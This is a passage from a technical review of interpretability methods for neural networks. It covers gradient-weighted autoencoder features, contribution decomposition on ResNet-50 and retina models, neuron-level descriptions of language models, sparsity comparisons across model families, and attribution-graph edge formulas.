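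where the three accuracies belong to the classifier after ablation, the biased classifier, and one trained directly on the intended concept. By this formula, the original SHIFT result without retraining scores $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)$, or about 0.86.

Marks and colleagues had used autoencoders throughout the model, but Karvonen and colleagues got good results with just one. It was a TopK autoencoder, a newer type that keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. If the classifier reads directly from the autoencoder's output, they can also calculate a feature's effect without running the model again. The effect is the difference in the feature's average activation between inputs with and without the concept, multiplied by the dot product of its decoder column and the classifier's weights. Features that are equally active on both kinds of input therefore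 have an effect of zero.

They also tried a faster version without a judge, which removes the features with the largest effects on a second classifier trained to detect gender. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025) adopted the faster version in a standard benchmark, and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses it to compare ways of training autoencoders. But this version needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. It measures whether a dictionary separates gender from profession, and no longer tests whether someone inspecting the features would notice the problem.

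*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) analyses a difficulty that TopK autoencoders create for feature circuits. Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the first two are active. Ablating a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8. The third feature then replaces the second, and the activations change from $(5, 3, 0)$ to $(5, 0, 2.9)$. A standard linear estimate assumes the same two features stay active and predicts $(5, 2.8, 0)$, which misses nearly all of the change.

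In five public pairs of TopK dictionaries on neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's correction adds the predicted change to each score and then selects the top $k$ again. On one pair, this reduced the median error from 73.9% to 12.1% of the size of the true change. The problem is much smaller for ReLU dictionaries, which Marks and colleagues used, because a ReLU feature's activation shrinks gradually to zero.

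However, when Li put the corrected activations back into the model, they predicted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs less accurately than the uncorrected ones. Swapping one feature for another changes the reconstructed vector more than the model's own vector changes. Some of the jumps therefore come from the dictionary's selection rule, so an accurate description of the features can still misrepresent the model.

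### Choosing influential features with gradients

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, also weight the features of an already trained dictionary. Their method is called Gradient Sparse Autoencoder (GradSAE), although it doesn't train an autoencoder. It estimates each feature's effect on the model's answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient, averages the estimates over the input's tokens, and keeps only the features with positive values.

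They used questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. They then zeroed the features that ranked highest by average activation or by GradSAE. The table gives the share of answers that still matched exactly. The larger number of features zeroed is half of the roughly 103 active on a typical input.

| Features zeroed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by GradSAE |
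|---|---|---|
| Top 1, layer 9 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10, layer 9 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 51 or so, layer 9 | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Top 51 or so, layer 20 | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| Top 51 or so, layer 31 | 69.5% | 6.5% |

Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Zeroing the lowest-ranked features did little harm under either ranking.

The activation-based and GradSAE lists, each about 51 features long, shared only 18% of their features. Across different questions about the same passage, the activation-based lists overlapped by 90% and the GradSAE lists by 50%. This makes sense if activations mostly reflect the passage, while GradSAE's weighted values also reflect the answer.

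The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of gradients. Features that are active on almost any text rank high by average activation, and a simple correction for how often a feature is active might remove many of them. GradSAE also passes the reconstruction to the later layers without adding back the error, so it cannot detect influential information outside the dictionary.

### Training a dictionary with gradients

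A standard autoencoder treats all reconstruction errors of the same size as equally bad, but some do far more damage than others. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, made random changes to GPT-2's activations and found that the size of the changes correlated only weakly with their effect on the loss. Their direction could alter the effect by a factor of 1,000. The gradient predicted the effect better than size did, especially for small changes and in later layers. A dictionary with limited space may therefore leave out a feature that has small activations but a strong influence on the output.

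Their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, changes how a TopK autoencoder picks its active features. It ranks each feature by

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\,\big|d_i \cdot \nabla_h L\big|,$$

where $L$ is the model's cross-entropy loss and $\nabla_h L$ is its gradient with respect to the activation vector. The second term is $\beta$ times a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the feature were absent. With $\beta = 10^5$, suppose one feature has an activation of 5 and a gradient of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, and another has an activation of 3 and a gradient of $4 \times 10^{-5}$. Their scores are $5 + 5 = 10$ and $3 + 12 = 15$, so the second feature ranks higher despite its lower activation.

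Training still minimises ordinary reconstruction error, but only the selected features are used in the reconstruction and updated, so the dictionary learns to describe activations mainly through influential directions. A feature with no gradient can still be selected if its activation is high enough, and results got worse when $\beta$ was so large that activations had little effect on selection.

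Compared with ordinary TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, g-SAEs had about the same reconstruction error and slightly less effect on the model's loss. With 32 active features per token, 34% of g-SAE features were dead (never active over five consecutive batches), against 43% for TopK. Three human raters found both kinds of feature about equally interpretable. Adding a g-SAE feature's direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the tokens associated with that feature by over five times as much, on average, as adding a TopK feature's direction. Most of this difference came from g-SAEs having fewer features with no effect, since the strongest features in both dictionaries were about equally strong.

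End-to-end autoencoders go further by training directly on the difference between the model's original output and its output after reconstruction. In Olmo and colleagues' tests, these autoencoders had even fewer dead features than g-SAEs, but human raters found their features slightly less interpretable. Other researchers, cited by Olmo and colleagues, suspect that such dictionaries achieve low losses by using activations unlike any the model normally produces. A g-SAE is less able to do this because it must also match the original activations.

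A g-SAE's selection rule uses the loss, which depends on the token that actually comes next, so the features it selects can depend on that token too. The same opening words may get different features in two texts that continue differently, even though the model's activations up to that point are identical. Running a g-SAE also requires a backward pass through part of the model, though the team found that this made little difference to the compute needed for training on GPT-2.

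### Contribution decomposition

Melander and colleagues train their autoencoders directly on contributions. Their method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), is designed to find groups of units that repeatedly and jointly affect a network's output. They applied it mainly to ResNet-50, which sorts images into 1,000 classes. Each hidden layer has many channels, and a channel applies the same filter at every position in the image, so its activation is a map with one number per position.

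For each of 50,000 images, Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps to estimate how much each channel contributed at each position to the highest logit. They summed these contributions over positions to get one number per channel and image. Computing these numbers for 16 layers took about four hours on one GPU. The hidden-layer version of integrated gradients in their supplement is the same integral as conductance.

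The contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations at every layer. The team measured this with the Hoyer index, which for $n$ values $c_j$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt n - \sum_j |c_j| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

The index is 0 if all the values are equal in size and 1 if only one is nonzero. For $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ it is about 0.74. The index for contributions rose with depth, so each decision depended on a smaller share of the channels in later layers. Contributions should differ somewhat from activations, since a contribution is small whenever either the activation or its effect is small.

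The team added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. If a channel contributes $+6$ in one part of an image and $-5$ in another, its net contribution of $+1$ understates its effect. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This relationship weakened with depth, so each later channel's contributions mostly had the same sign. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels make both kinds of contribution because edges and textures are strongly correlated across an image, and the network has to remove these correlations. Cells in the retina do something similar when they respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings.

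The team then trained an autoencoder on the contributions for each layer. Its dictionary entries, called modes, are lists of nonnegative weights, one per channel. A mode's loading on an image is its activation in the autoencoder. In the standard setup, loadings lie between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder sets any below 0.9 to zero, so a mode is either off or almost fully on. If a mode has weights of 8 and 5 on two channels, turning it on adds about 8 and 5 to their reconstructed contributions. On average, the autoencoders explained 85% of the variance in contributions, and similar autoencoders trained on activations explained 84%.

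Contribution modes matched image classes better than activation modes did, especially in intermediate layers. The measure of this match was the correlation between a mode's loadings and a variable that is 1 for images of a given class and 0 for all others. Modes also matched classes better than single channels did, which supports the idea that channels work in groups.

Although the training used no class labels, the contributions already depend on the class that the network predicts, because they are contributions to that class's logit. In the last layer, a channel's contribution is its average activation times its weight for the predicted class. Suppose a channel has an average activation of 4 on two images, and its weight is 3 for "violin" and $-1$ for "panda". If the network predicts "violin" for one image and "panda" for the other, the contributions are 12 and $-4$, even though the average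 activations are the same. An autoencoder trained only on the gradients would show how much of the features' match with classes comes from this dependence.

### Removing and keeping channels

Ablation is a better test because it measures the effect on the network's answers. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the mode that matched it best and ranked the channels by their weights in that mode. They then removed the top channels and measured accuracy on the target class and on another class chosen at random. They also ran the test keeping only the top channels.

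Contribution modes were better than activation modes in both tests. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the spider class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the top channels produced a network that recognised black widows and almost nothing else. Removal became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. The method also worked for broader categories. Removing the channels associated with dogs in any of several late layers left the network unable to classify dogs.

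These results show that the contribution estimates identify channels the network needs. They don't show how much the autoencoder adds, because the tests compare contribution modes only with activation modes and random classes, not with the simpler method of ranking channels by their average contribution to a class. For pandas, the best-matching mode had a correlation of 0.6 with the average contributions, so the two methods would probably choose different channels.

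The team also calculated which pixels acted through a mode's channels. Two modes associated with violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes. The modes therefore seem to represent features that several classes share, at least in these examples.

In the residual stream and attention layers of ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images, activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did, but removing the activation modes' top channels was less effective. In the later half of the residual stream, removing these channels even hurt other classes more than the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some channels there represent a class strongly while pushing the output away from it. Their overall results were weaker for ViT-B than for ResNet-50, perhaps because adding up contributions over image patches suits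 transformers less well.

CODEC has not yet produced modes for a large language model, but its first step has been timed on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters. For an input of 128 tokens, this step took about 8 seconds with integrated gradients and 0.7 seconds with activation multiplied by gradient.

### Models of the retina

The researchers also applied CODEC to small networks that predict how ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, respond to natural scenes. The networks have three layers, with eight channels in each of the first two. Earlier work had found that their hidden units closely resemble recordings from interneurons, the cells between the eye's light receptors and its ganglion cells, though the networks were not trained on those recordings.

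The team chose surprisal as the output because there is no predicted class here. Surprisal is $-\log_2 P(r)$, where $P(r)$ is the probability of the joint response $r$ of all the ganglion cells. A unit contributes positively if it makes the response more unusual.

Different modes drove the cells at different times. Melander and colleagues grouped cells by the modes that drove them and found the same three groups using either the first or the second layer. They also examined each cell's instantaneous receptive field, the pattern of light that would most increase its response at that moment. One mode acting alone produced similar patterns in different cells. When several modes acted together, the pattern changed with the combination, from a simple spot with an opposing surround to oriented or textured shapes. This may explain why a cell's receptive field varies over time. The finding is about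 model neurons, and they present it as a source of hypotheses for experiments on real ones.

### Are contributions better training data?

The ResNet-50 tests support training on contributions when the aim is to control one kind of output, but a dictionary trained this way is incomplete as a general description of a network. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two outputs, $y = 2a_1$ and $w = 3a_2$. The contributions to $y$ are $2a_1$ and 0. An autoencoder trained on them can't learn anything about $a_2$, however much it varies, so a researcher who later wants to explain $w$ has to train a new one.

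Language models often carry information that affects only later predictions. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete". But at "managers", the model is predicting "like", which agrees with "managers", so the grammatical number of "athlete" is irrelevant. A dictionary trained on contributions to the immediate next token could therefore miss the feature that stores this number at "managers", while one trained on activations is more likely to find it.

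CODEC also discards information about suppression, because its modes use only positive contributions. Showing suppression is among the main advantages of contributions over activations, but Melander and colleagues leave negative contributions for future work. Even with both signs, contributions lose some information. An activation of 2 with an average gradient of 3 gives a contribution of 6, as does an activation of 6 with an average gradient of 1, and an autoencoder given only the contribution can't distinguish the two cases.

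The choice of output can change which features seem important. Suppose the earlier model with only two possible tokens, "France" and "Italy", predicts "France".

| Feature responds to | Added to the "France" logit | Added to the "Italy" logit | Contribution to the top logit | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European countries | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Paris | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The feature for European countries raises both logits by 3, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it has no effect on the prediction. Its contribution to the difference between the logits is therefore zero, even though the top logit makes it look like the more important feature. The CODEC team tried both the top logit and the difference between the top two logits. They found that contributions to the difference were about as sparse and that autoencoders could reconstruct them well, but the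 same channels aren't necessarily important for both.

Measuring a unit's contribution to surprisal instead of firing rate can reverse the contribution's sign. If a ganglion cell usually fires 5 times per second, rates of 1 and 9 may be equally surprising. A unit that lowers the rate from 5 to 1 contributes negatively to the firing rate but positively to surprisal.

Other methods that learn from gradients face similar choices. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) learn directions in a network's parameters from the gradient of the difference between its output and a reference output. They considered a uniform output, which would favour directions that affect unusually high or low values, and the average output, which might be unlike any the network produces, but settled on the output for another randomly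 chosen input. They did not rigorously compare the three, though all seemed to work in early trials on toy networks. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) learns a dictionary from the gradients of training documents after scaling every gradient to the same length. This scaling removes differences in effect size, which determine much of what CODEC learns.

For most purposes, it seems better to train a dictionary on activations and weight its features afterwards, because researchers can then recalculate the weights for a new output without learning new features. But the dictionary may have left out influential features with small activations, and later weighting cannot restore them. Gradient-aware training like that of Olmo and colleagues addresses this while still reconstructing the activations, but in tests so far, all on versions of GPT-2, it has improved the model's loss only slightly.

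## Neurons described by what they contribute

Sparse dictionaries became popular largely because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons and argued that much of the difficulty came from how researchers had studied them. Researchers had usually described a neuron by the texts that activate it most. These groups also examined what the neuron adds to the residual stream and whether the output depends on it. If researchers can describe neurons well this way, they don't have to train a dictionary or accept the errors in its reconstructions.

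### What a neuron adds

A neuron adds a fixed vector $w_u$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $n_u$. Only the activation depends on the text, so Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

Neurons in most current language models have two sets of incoming weights, $p_u$ and $q_u$, instead of the single set described earlier:

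$$n_u = \text{SiLU}(p_u \cdot h')\,(q_u \cdot h').$$

The first factor, the gate, stays close to zero unless $p_u \cdot h'$ is positive. The second factor can have either sign. If $p_u \cdot h' = 2$, the gate is 1.76, so the neuron adds $5.28\,w_u$ when the second factor is 3 and $-5.28\,w_u$ when it is $-3$. The two signs can promote entirely different tokens, so researchers often describe each sign, or pole, separately.

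For an output $M$, the activation-times-gradient estimate of the neuron's effect is

$$n_u\,(w_u \cdot \nabla M),$$

where $\nabla M$ is the gradient with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's block. A description based on top-activating texts explains the first factor, $n_u$, and leaves out the second.

### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement had to be much larger when made of neurons than of dictionary features. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong numbers, because earlier work treated the entries of an MLP block's output, $\sum_u n_u w_u$, as its neurons. Each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the block, and nothing in the architecture encourages single entries to be meaningful. The activations $n_u$ are a better choice because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

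They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, using the same agreement tasks. For each task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons with the largest estimated effects on the difference in logits between the two verb forms. On 40 new pairs, they then replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the chosen neurons' activations with their averages, which should eliminate the model's preference for the correct verb.

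The reverse test can detect backups. In the earlier example of $y = \max(a, b)$ with both at 5, a circuit containing only $a$ passes the first test, since $y$ stays at 5 without $b$. It fails the reverse test because $b$ alone also keeps $y$ at 5.

With integrated gradients, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, though somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. RelP closed the gap with autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests. Neuron circuits were also much smaller than MLP output circuits in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the researchers selected neurons without matched sentences, using zero as the baseline.

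These results remove one argument for dictionaries, that neurons need much larger circuits. They don't settle whether people can understand the neurons in those circuits. Arora and colleagues examined this in a second experiment, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for outputting a capital city and one for outputting "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six groups in another model.

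To check the labels, the team multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but scaling the group for the concept of a state did not. A single neuron in the group for saying a capital could change the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") in most of 50 similar questions. Its automatic description, which is about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals, explains when the neuron activates but gives only a slight indication of what it does.

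The tests are good evidence for most of the labels on the 23 neurons, but the team chose those neurons because they had sensible descriptions. The other 234 also passed the contribution threshold, and nobody knows how many have an equally clear role. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study, suggests that neurons with large effects are easier to interpret than average. Most neurons in Gemma-2-2B looked uninterpretable, with activations spread over many unrelated tokens. The study compared two similar prompts and ranked neurons by the difference in activation multiplied by the gradient. Changing the top 100 neurons shifted the logits by 11.06 in the intended direction, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The top neurons also had sharper activation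 peaks, averaging 7.95 standard deviations against 4.13 for all neurons. However, the ranking favours neurons whose activation changes a lot, so it would probably select some sharply peaked neurons even if sharp peaks had nothing to do with interpretability. The work took about 20 hours and used few prompts.

### Reading the output vector

Applying the model's final matrix directly to a neuron's output vector, as Arad and colleagues did with dictionary features, misses the neuron's effects through later layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead uses the J-lens, which includes those effects on average.

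The calculation begins by nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the last layer changes, as Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains. Averaging the response over many positions and prompts gives a matrix $J$ for that layer. The lens multiplies the neuron's vector by $J$, then applies the model's final rescaling and final matrix:

$$\text{token scores} = W_{\text{vocab}}\,\text{norm}(J w_u).$$

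Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and at the last layer the first promotes "Italy" and the second promotes "France". A neuron in an early layer adds $w_u = (1, 0)$, which seems to promote "Italy". If later layers usually turn this into $J w_u = (0.2, 1.5)$, the lens correctly gives "France" the higher score.

The J-lens is closely related to the estimate $n_u(w_u \cdot \nabla M)$. It replaces the gradient on one input with an average over many inputs, so it describes the usual effect of the neuron's output, which may differ from the effect on a particular input. Shone and Dunlap therefore tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

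The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It helps the model output "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of $-w_u$, which promotes "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because password cracking and the Gospels have little in common, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

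Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This kind of polysemanticity would be a bigger problem than the John neuron's, because a neuron whose vector promoted both "John" and "guitar" would promote "guitar" whenever the model used it to promote "John", and other neurons would have to cancel the error.

It doesn't rule out every kind of mixture. The lens translates vectors into tokens, but a vector may matter mainly because later layers use it to track grammar or position, in which case its token scores might reveal little about its role. Whether two concepts count as unrelated is also partly a matter of judgement.

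Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Removing one neuron at a time could therefore make each look unimportant, even though the vector it adds is readable.

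### Whether strong activations are the important ones

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on weak activations. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so in each layer a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. At every token, the team kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

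The researchers ranked the neurons by raw activation, without using gradients or causal importance. They also report that neurons have most of their influence on later parts of the model when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range of values. Activation strength and importance therefore seem to agree fairly often, at least for deciding which activations to ignore. The claim that activation is a poor guide to effect, illustrated by the earlier ReLU example, seems to matter less for weak activations than for strong ones.

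But removing the weak activations doesn't show that all 320 strong ones matter. Some may have no effect on the output, like the linking-verb piece in "the challenge is enormous". Ranking them by effect could show how many the model doesn't need. The average loss can also obscure large increases on a few tokens. An average rise of 0.058 could mean that the loss rises by 0.058 on every token, or by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and not at all on the others.

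Older evidence from image models suggests the opposite. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. They then calculated what share of each channel's total impact came from the images that activated it most.

| Images with the highest activation | Average share of the channel's impact |
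|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

One channel responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A researcher who looked only at its top images would miss the animals. One popular method of describing channels uses the top 15 images, which account for less than 0.3% of the average channel's impact.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Oikarinen and Weng added up the absolute size of every change in loss. If removing a channel raises the loss by 0.01 on 50 images and lowers it by 0.01 on 50 others, their total is 1.0, although the average loss stays the same. Tigges and colleagues removed all the weak activations together and measured the average loss, so helpful and harmful effects could cancel. The networks are also very different, and even in ResNet-50 the impact became more concentrated with depth,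 with the top 10% of images accounting for 12% of it in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

A language model can therefore do without most weak activations and still perform well on average. This doesn't justify describing a neuron from a handful of its strongest examples, because even the top 3% of activations contain a huge number of examples in a large body of text.

### How many jobs a neuron has

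Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do when they are strongly active by tracing which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later neurons used it. They grouped each neuron's activations by these connections and called each group a mode. One neuron, for example, has a mode for Colorado and a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more causally important than the rest, though the team accepts that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

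This method can describe a neuron differently than its top-activating passages would suggest. Two passages about unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode if the same parts of the model produce and use the activation in both. A neuron may also respond to two subjects but affect later parts of the model for only one of them. Weighting its modes by their effects would then leave one main function.

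The team had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and write short descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers used the predictions in place of the real activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
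- **Writing new inputs.** The agents wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy. A description such as "American states" is too broad for a Colorado neuron, but it would still distinguish the neuron's passages from most random text. Simulation is more demanding because it requires the right activation strength at each token. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could repair at most 0.008 of this, a score of 73% means the simulation based on the description repaired about 0.006. This score leaves a noticeable gap, but it is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what matters when the neurons are strongly active.

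Cammarata made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a widely read October 2026 essay also from Goodfire. Based on preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

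Some of a neuron's functions seem unrelated until researchers consider the text that comes next. One neuron responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" was about to follow, which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding words. Other cases make sense given how the neuron changed during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this gradual extension recursive generalization.

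These explanations are plausible, but people can often find some connection between two subjects after the fact. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. The prediction tests by Tigges and colleagues are stronger evidence, because a wrong description would do badly on them even if it sounded reasonable.

### Superposition in neurons

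Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains why neurons looked confusing. In the best-known example, from InceptionV1, a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Researchers had assumed the network was storing the car there to recover later. Cammarata, who helped find the original circuit, now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. After improvements to the network's architecture that left its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. This is strong evidence about one image model, but it can't establish how language models store information.

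In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) defends a narrower view. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons, and thinks it would cause too much interference if it occurred everywhere. Linsefors's other reason is that VPD found fewer live MLP pieces than the model has neurons. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 12,288 neurons, but only 9,972 pieces remained alive across all its matrices, including those for attention. If the neurons held many more mechanisms than there are neurons, one might expect more pieces. But several mechanisms can merge into one rank-one piece, so there could be more mechanisms than pieces.

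### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many of the strongest activations each model had to keep, instead of fixing the number of neurons. The table covers the four families of dense models, which use the same MLPs for every token.

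| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose. Larger models are therefore harder to describe in full, even though a larger share of their neurons can be ignored.

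The study also qualifies the original figure of 7.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues had left intact the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts chosen by the router. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the proportion kept to about 18%. Choosing the strongest activations from all the active neurons together lowers it to 12%. Both figures are still lower than the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

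The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so they can't respond to a wider range. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study doesn't include this test for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

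This doesn't contradict the finding that individual neurons have readable roles, because inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested how well they can be labelled. Even if a model had 286,000 neurons whose activity mattered at one token, each could have a clear description, though no person could read all the descriptions. The figure is also an upper limit on the number needed, since another way of choosing neurons might preserve the loss with fewer.

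Unlike ranking by activation, weighting by effect can select neurons for one particular output. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain a choice between two verb forms. Preserving the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary is a much larger task, so the number of neurons it requires isn't directly comparable. The smaller number is more relevant to someone with a specific question about a model's answer.

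How well the descriptions work on unusual text is also an open question. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so the choice of test data matters a great deal. The post suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and comparing each explanation with what someone could predict just by reading the prompt. For example, a Colorado neuron's description may predict its activations very well on a travel guide, where the prompt already makes the subject obvious.

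## From weighted activations to an account of an output

A weighted activation describes one part of a network on one input, so researchers have to combine many of them to explain an output. The simplest way is to list the parts that mattered most. An attribution graph also shows the connections between those parts. Researchers can also treat parts that regularly matter together as a single group, or look for connections that hold on every input.

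### A ranked list

Bushnaq and colleagues' small model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". The two pieces with the largest direct attributions to that token are 3.mlp.down:1414 and 2.mlp.down:1560, from the output matrices of the MLP blocks in layers 3 and 2. They report that removing 1414 lowers the probability to 0.158, removing 1560 lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability goes to other closing marks such as ")", so the two pieces seem to affect which closing mark the model predicts more than whether it predicts one at all.

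A list like this shows a researcher which pieces to inspect, but not how they are connected. Piece 1560 also feeds pieces that activate 1414, so some of its effect passes through 1414, but the list makes the two look like separate causes. The list also leaves out how information about "<" reached the position of "v", three tokens later.

### The edges of an attribution graph

The nodes of a VPD attribution graph are the input tokens, the output, and pieces at particular token positions. An edge estimates how strongly a source piece $s$ influences a target piece $t$ on this input. The estimate starts from activation times gradient, $a_s\,\partial a_t/\partial a_s$, where $a_s = V_s\cdot\varphi$.

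An ordinary gradient includes every route from source to target. Suppose that $a_s = 2$, that an intermediate piece has the activation $a_m = 2a_s = 4$, and that the target's activation is

$$a_t = 3a_s + 4a_m = 22.$$

The gradient of $a_t$ with respect to $a_s$ is $3 + 4\times2 = 11$, which gives the source an attribution of 22. The intermediate piece gets $4\times4 = 16$. The two attributions add up to 38 because the route through the intermediate piece counts twice.

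To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues block the gradient at every piece except the source. Only the direct gradient of 3 remains, so the source's edge is $3\times2 = 6$. Together with the 16 from the intermediate piece, this gives 22. The source's indirect influence still appears in the graph, as an edge from the source to the intermediate piece followed by another to the target. Finally, they multiply by the source's causal importance:

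$$\text{attr}(s\to t) = g_s\,a_s\left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)_{\text{direct}}.$$

In "the challenge is enormous", the linking-verb piece 1.attn.q:308 has a high activation but an importance of 0, so all its outgoing edges disappear. Removing edges this way makes the graph much smaller, but $g_s$ measures the source's importance to the output, not to a particular target. A source therefore loses its edges when $g_s = 0$, even if it changes the target's activation a great deal, and keeps its edges along every route if it matters through one of them.

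Most edges connect pieces at the same position. Inside an attention block, an edge can also run from a key or value piece at an earlier position to an output piece at the current position.

### Graphs made from transcoder features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a similar formula for cross-layer transcoder features. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the direct gradient of the target's pre-activation input with respect to $a_s$. The formula has no factor like $g$. The features are already sparse, with around a hundred active at each token position, and pruning removes the ones that matter little to the output.

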